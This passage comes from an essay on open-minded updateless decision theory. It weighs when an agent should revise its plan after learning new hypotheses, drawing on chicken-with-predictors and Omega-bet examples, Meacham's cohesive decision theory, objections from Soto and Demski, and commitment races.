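| Digit of pi | the proof shapes the prior | the proof counts as an observation | how the librarian classifies reasoning |
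| Puppies or rainbows | values stop at people's own world | values cover the other world almost as fully | how far the values reach |

The open-minded agent and the updating agent both have the new hypothesis, so its newness does not explain why they differ. An ordinary updateless agent that had been aware of every hypothesis from the start would differ from the updating agent in much the same places. Only the open-minded agent reconsiders its plan when it learns of a new hypothesis but not when it makes a new observation. The complaint about reasons is that this line is ad hoc, drawn only because it gives the verdicts its inventors wanted.

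### What the old plan had already taken into account

The most promising defence appeals to what the agent decided at time 0. Suppose Alice knows about both types of predictor when she makes her plan, and decides to dare even if the predictor dares. The predictor then dares. This is new evidence, but she already counted the crash, weighted by its probability, when she scored the plan. If she swerves, she overrules a decision she made with this situation in mind. But a type of predictor she had never conceived of contributed nothing to the score, so she has no earlier judgement about it to overrule. Her earlier self would presumably have left the matter to a later self who had thought of it.

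Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. She can think the same of a later self with more hypotheses, so she could have reason to defer to it. One objection is that an agent always does best, by its own calculation, if it acts on its own prior. Demski answered a similar objection by saying that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full.

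The earlier Alice has a reason to defer to a later self who has more hypotheses, and to refuse advice from one who has made more observations. A later Alice who has seen the dare and conditions on it will always advise swerving, which invites normal predictors to dare. If the later Alice instead knows about more types but still scores policies from time 0, her advice is meant to improve the average over all the games the earlier Alice might have to play.

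This gives a principle, though it differs slightly from the slogan. The agent accepts corrections to its view of which policy is best overall, but rejects advice that considers only the course of events it turned out to be in. It applies the same rule to an observation it had never conceived of. For example, Alice treats the file on past predictors as one of several files she might have found.

The defence is weaker for Alice than for the librarian. The librarian had no plan for Omega's bet, whereas Alice planned to respond to a dare by daring back. Her defender has to say that when she chose this response, she believed she would never need to carry it out, and so never really weighed its downsides.

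The other problem is that Alice's more aware self does not always make better plans. When a predictor told her about crazy types but not about bluffers, revising her plan made her worse off by 0.2 according to her fully aware prior. When she learned everything relevant and crazy predictors had a probability of one half, revising made her better off by 4. If these were the only two kinds of revelation, her earlier self should defer to her later self unless the misleading kind was more than twenty times as common. Deferring therefore seems a good bet in most settings, but not when an opponent chooses what she learns. The earlier Alice also couldn't do this calculation, because she hadn't conceived of crazy types or bluffers.

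### When the plan is impossible

An agent can discover a new rule that forbids the move it had planned. Macé and colleagues raise this as a difficulty for closed-minded agents, but it also supports the view that every updateless theory needs some way to revise a plan. If so, critics can't object to a theory merely because it allows revision.

They can still object that a closed-minded agent doesn't need to revise this much, since it could switch to the nearest plan that the rules allow and leave its prior alone. But the nearest plan can be hard to identify. Suppose a traveller plans to take her horse across a river by ferry on the third day, and learns that the ferry doesn't carry horses. She could leave the horse behind and keep to her schedule, or keep the horse and ride two days upstream to a ford. To tell which is nearer to her original plan, she has to decide whether the horse or the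 schedule mattered more. She also needs to know how likely the ford is to be passable and what she would face on the other side without a horse. She is then comparing plans again, and her old prior is a poor guide because she formed it on the assumption that the horse could board.

Soto, who also uses the board-game example, suspects that the fallback rules people find intuitive implicitly involve some updating. Soto approves of this and thinks real agents do something similar.

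The argument from necessity covers only plans that the agent can't carry out. It doesn't cover Alice, who could still dare after she thought of crazy predictors, or the fruit grower, who could still leave her crop on the trees. But it would be strange to revise only when necessary. Suppose a player in a board game discovers a rule that makes her planned move illegal. In another version of the game, the rule makes the move legal but loses her the game immediately. An agent that revises only when it has to would look for a better move in the first version and play the losing move in the second. That is a reason to revise in both versions, although it depends on how bad the outcome is and not on necessity.

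### Meacham's theory of plans

Philosophers had reasons to judge plans from a starting point before anyone worried about updateless agents with missing hypotheses. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the next is worth 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking any one piece adds to her total and doesn't change whether she takes infinitely many. An Eve who decides piece by piece therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had planned to take the first hundred and stop, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

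No one in this story predicts Eve. Her case is an exception to the rule that step-by-step choice and planning agree within a single course of events. That rule relied on working backwards from the last decision, and Eve has no last decision.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that Eve does badly because she can't bind herself to a plan, and that a bad result only such agents suffer doesn't count against a decision theory. Meacham rejects this argument. A reader of the 2023 proposal pointed out that Meacham's paper ends with cohesive decision theory, in which the agent estimates its initial probabilities and acts on the plan that scores best by them. The reader thought open-mindedness would fit well with this theory.

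The proposers agreed. One version of the theory uses an "ur-prior", a hypothetical starting point that need not match anything the agent ever believed. The proposers suggested reading this as the prior the agent would or should have had if it had been more aware. On that reading, the ur-prior changes when the agent becomes more aware, and the ranking of plans often changes with it.

So the idea of judging plans by a prior one never held was not invented to rescue updatelessness. That helps the librarian, who has to defend a probability of one half for a coin she hadn't heard of, but it doesn't settle where to draw the line between new hypotheses and new evidence. Cohesive decision theory explains why Eve should keep to her plan when the next piece arrives. The proposers added that she should reconsider when something new occurs to her, and they still need the argument from deference, or something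 like it, to justify that step.

### Choosing what to learn

Soto's main objection applies to any theory that tries to combine the benefits of learning with those of commitment. Soto argues that an agent can't get both by taking in all the information and then deciding which of it to use. If the procedure for deciding depends on all the information, the agent has already lost the strategic advantage of ignoring some of it. If the procedure doesn't depend on the information, the agent is updateless and isn't using what it learned.

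To see the dilemma, suppose Alice has an assistant who opens her messages before a game. If the assistant passes on whatever would help her most at that moment, the assistant will tell her when the predictor has dared, because knowing this saves her 9. Normal predictors will foresee this and dare. If the assistant passes on nothing, she is safe from normal predictors but will never hear about crazy types.

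Alice can take a middle course by telling the assistant in advance to pass on descriptions of any kind of predictor she has never heard of, but to hold back reports of what this predictor has done. The assistant reads everything but uses it only to decide what to pass on. Alice still learns something, and a normal predictor can no longer influence her merely by daring. Soto would not deny this. Yudkowsky had objected that updateless agents needn't fear information, and Soto agreed in reply that such an agent can decide beforehand to let an action depend on something it will learn later.

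Soto argues that the decision may be a bad one, and that the best instruction to the assistant depends on what Alice believes. A normal predictor can write to her describing crazy predictors, and under her instruction the assistant lets the message through. Soto and Demski's joint work left open exactly what an agent should update on, which Soto calls a free parameter. Infinitely many theories lie between updating on nothing and updating on everything, including the Eventual Learning family, which has an adjustable delay.

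In Soto's view, open-minded updatelessness doesn't escape the trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. It only explores which partial commitments look good given what people now know about game theory. Soto adds that others dispute this. But the proposers themselves showed that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation through growing awareness and follow the policy it considers best, which supports Soto's main point. Alice above the threshold gives up some strategic advantage to use what she has learned.

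That doesn't make her choice of what to learn arbitrary. If the deference argument works, it gives her a reason to set the free parameter where she does. But she can't prove that this setting will serve her well against every opponent.

An open-minded agent can weigh any punishment it foresees for staying open-minded. One reply to Soto adds that if the agent foresees none, believing that open-mindedness will do more harm than good would be arbitrary, so the agent may as well stay open-minded.

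That is shaky, because with no specific reasons on either side it would be just as arbitrary to expect more good than harm. There are also cases between having specific reasons and having none. Someone whom market traders have cheated three times, each time with an unfamiliar trick, has reason to be careful on the fourth visit even if they can't describe the next trick. Agents in a commitment race have a similarly general reason. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that updatelessness seems to prevent commitments that overlook basic contingencies, but leaves agents with an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. An open-minded agent depends on others whenever they can choose which possibilities it hears about.

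Another critic of existing updateless theories would draw the line at the present. Updateless theorists disagree about how far back time 0 should be, and some would place it before the agent existed, when the agent could have known only what pure reason can establish. The critic thinks that a prior which captures nothing about reality is merely a mistaken belief, and that an agent committed to one may stay stupid forever. On the critic's alternative, an agent uses everything it knows now to choose a policy for the future. A librarian who did this would refuse Omega's first request, since she would already know that the coin had landed tails. If Omega then promised to toss a fresh coin every week, she would commit to paying from the second week on.

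This needs no reconstructed prior, and the present moment is easier to identify than the boundary between hypotheses and evidence. But it makes an agent's actions depend heavily on timing. Two librarians who agree about Omega and the coin will act differently if one heard about the bet a minute before the toss and the other a minute after. The critic also concedes that an agent free to modify itself may choose its policy when it is created, when it knows almost nothing. It would then be stuck with the sort of prior the critic wanted to avoid.

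### Learning which prior is correct

Demski defends revision on different grounds. Suppose we knew exactly what people value and could build an updateless AI to pursue it, but still had to choose its prior. The interlocutor in Demski's dialogue says we should give it our own prior, but we don't know precisely what that is. Say we have narrowed it to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and the AI will be able to find out which is ours. An AI that assigns them even odds and stays updateless might do something catastrophic according to P₁, even if P₁ is our prior. The interlocutor agrees that the AI should update on which candidate is correct. Demski replies that people are in the AI's position too, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

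A commenter thought an ordinary updateless AI would cope. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another costs whoever opens it $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. The AI will plan to do the calculation and open the one with $100, or to leave both shut if it lacks the time. Demski agreed that some cases work like this. The problem arises with hypotheses that also assign value to what happens where they are false, as some did in the rainbow example.

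Demski's argument may justify more changes to the prior than open-minded updatelessness allows. It applies both to a prior that leaves out a hypothesis and to one that gives familiar hypotheses the wrong weight. Suppose half of all predictors are crazy. An Alice who has never thought of crazy predictors dares and loses 5 on average, and so does an Alice who has thought of them but gives them a probability of 0.01. If either one comes to see what her prior should have been, she will save 4 by yielding. It is hard to see why only the first Alice should be allowed to yield for this reason.

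Someone could reply that revision has to stop somewhere, and that missing hypotheses provide a clear place. An agent that finds a missing hypothesis knows its prior was incomplete, but it can never be certain that a prior over familiar hypotheses is wrong, so it would have to choose a threshold for giving that prior up. Statisticians routinely choose such thresholds, however. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, studies a decision-maker who adopts a new model when the old one fails a test, which breaks the rule of conditioning. This exposes the decision-maker to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But if the changes of model are rare, the losses are small, and the decision-maker comes close to following a consistent plan.

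If occasional revision does little harm, it needn't be confined to new hypotheses. But it may do more harm when someone is predicting the agent. Suppose Alice has always known about crazy predictors and gives them a probability of 0.001. Always daring scores −0.01 on average. She also resolves to drop her prior whenever something happens that it gave less than a 1 per cent chance. If she always dares, the predictor dares with probability 0.001, so seeing a dare would make her drop her prior, decide that crazy predictors are common, and swerve. Normal predictors foresee this and dare. The exception she meant to make in one game out of a thousand now applies in every game, and she loses 1 each time instead of an average of 0.01.

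Rare revisions are safe only if nobody else can trigger them. The same is true of new hypotheses, so they are not safe just because they are new. In this respect, the critic is right that the usual line between new hypotheses and new evidence is in the wrong place.

The proposers did not hold strictly to that line, since they also let reflection on principles change the weight of familiar hypotheses. This fits the principle behind deference. Alice may revise when she has reason to think a different prior would have been right at time 0, whether the old one was incomplete or badly weighted, but not merely because she has found out which course of events she is in. The coin's landing tails gives the librarian no reason to think one half was the wrong probability for heads. A dare gives Alice little reason to think 0.05 was wrong, because that probability allows for the occasional crazy predictor.

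Put this way, the distinction is not ad hoc, but it is harder to apply. Anyone can check whether a hypothesis was on a list, but it takes judgement to tell whether an observation shows that a prior was wrong or only that something unlikely happened. Alice has to make that judgement while a car is coming towards her.

### Whether an open-minded agent would stay open-minded

We can test a decision theory without appealing to intuitions by asking whether an agent that follows it would choose to keep following it. Meacham, taking up a question raised by Brian Skyrms, notes that even a good theory can fail this test for reasons that aren't flaws in the theory. The agent may expect to forget something, such as how a coin landed, or it may care about happiness now but expect to care only about money later. It may also expect to lapse, like an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening in a bar if she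 could trust herself not to drink.

Evidential decision theory fails even when none of these excuses applies. Suppose a predictor puts $1 million in a transparent box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box, and always puts $1,000 in a second transparent box. An agent that follows the theory takes both boxes whatever it sees, so it usually finds only the $1,000. By the theory's own calculation, the agent would have done better with a rule of always leaving the second box. An open-minded agent that understands the set-up already follows that rule.

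Macé and colleagues think that an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.
- Others respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, all else being equal.

They present this as their opinion. A rigorous version would need to model what the agent believes about its future beliefs after its awareness has grown, and they left that for later work.

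If they are right, open-minded and updating agents have different reasons to bind themselves. Suppose an updating librarian hears about Omega's bet before the toss. She would accept a binding contract to pay on tails, and would spend up to $4,950 to get it. She loses nothing by thinking, she expects to believe only what the evidence supports, and Omega cares what she would do but not how she decides. So none of the three conditions holds, but she still wants to stop her later self from choosing freely. An open-minded librarian doesn't need the contract, because she would pay on tails without it.

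The second condition resembles Meacham's innocent excuses, but it matters more because it covers leakage. Suppose Alice knows about both types and gives crazy predictors a probability of 0.05. She expects that a dare will make her think of another possibility, that she will then rework her prior, and that a tenth of the dare's effect will leak into it. Her probability for crazy predictors would rise to 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.145, and she would swerve. Since normal predictors would foresee this, she would score −1. If she locks in her plan now, she scores −0.5. An open-minded agent that doubts its ability to keep evidence out of its prior therefore has a reason to stop being open-minded.

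The third condition can apply even to an agent with perfect judgement, if staying open-minded makes the agent harder for others to simulate. Suppose that one in five normal predictors misjudges an open-minded Alice and dares when it should have swerved. These predictors count as crazy, so the proportion of crazy predictors rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.24. Alice then scores −2.4 if she always dares and −1 if she yields, so she should yield. If closing her mind made her perfectly predictable, she could dare and score −0.5. She should close it if the chance to revise her plan later is worth less than 0.5 to her.

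In both examples Alice becomes a closed-minded agent, not an updating one, so neither supports the claim that open-mindedness collapses into updating. But they do support Kokotajlo's doubt about what the proposal achieves in a commitment race. If rivals reward agents for being easy to predict, an open-minded AI and an updating AI may both commit to a plan as early as they can. Each would then be stuck with the hypotheses it had at that moment, which is the danger open-mindedness was supposed to remove.
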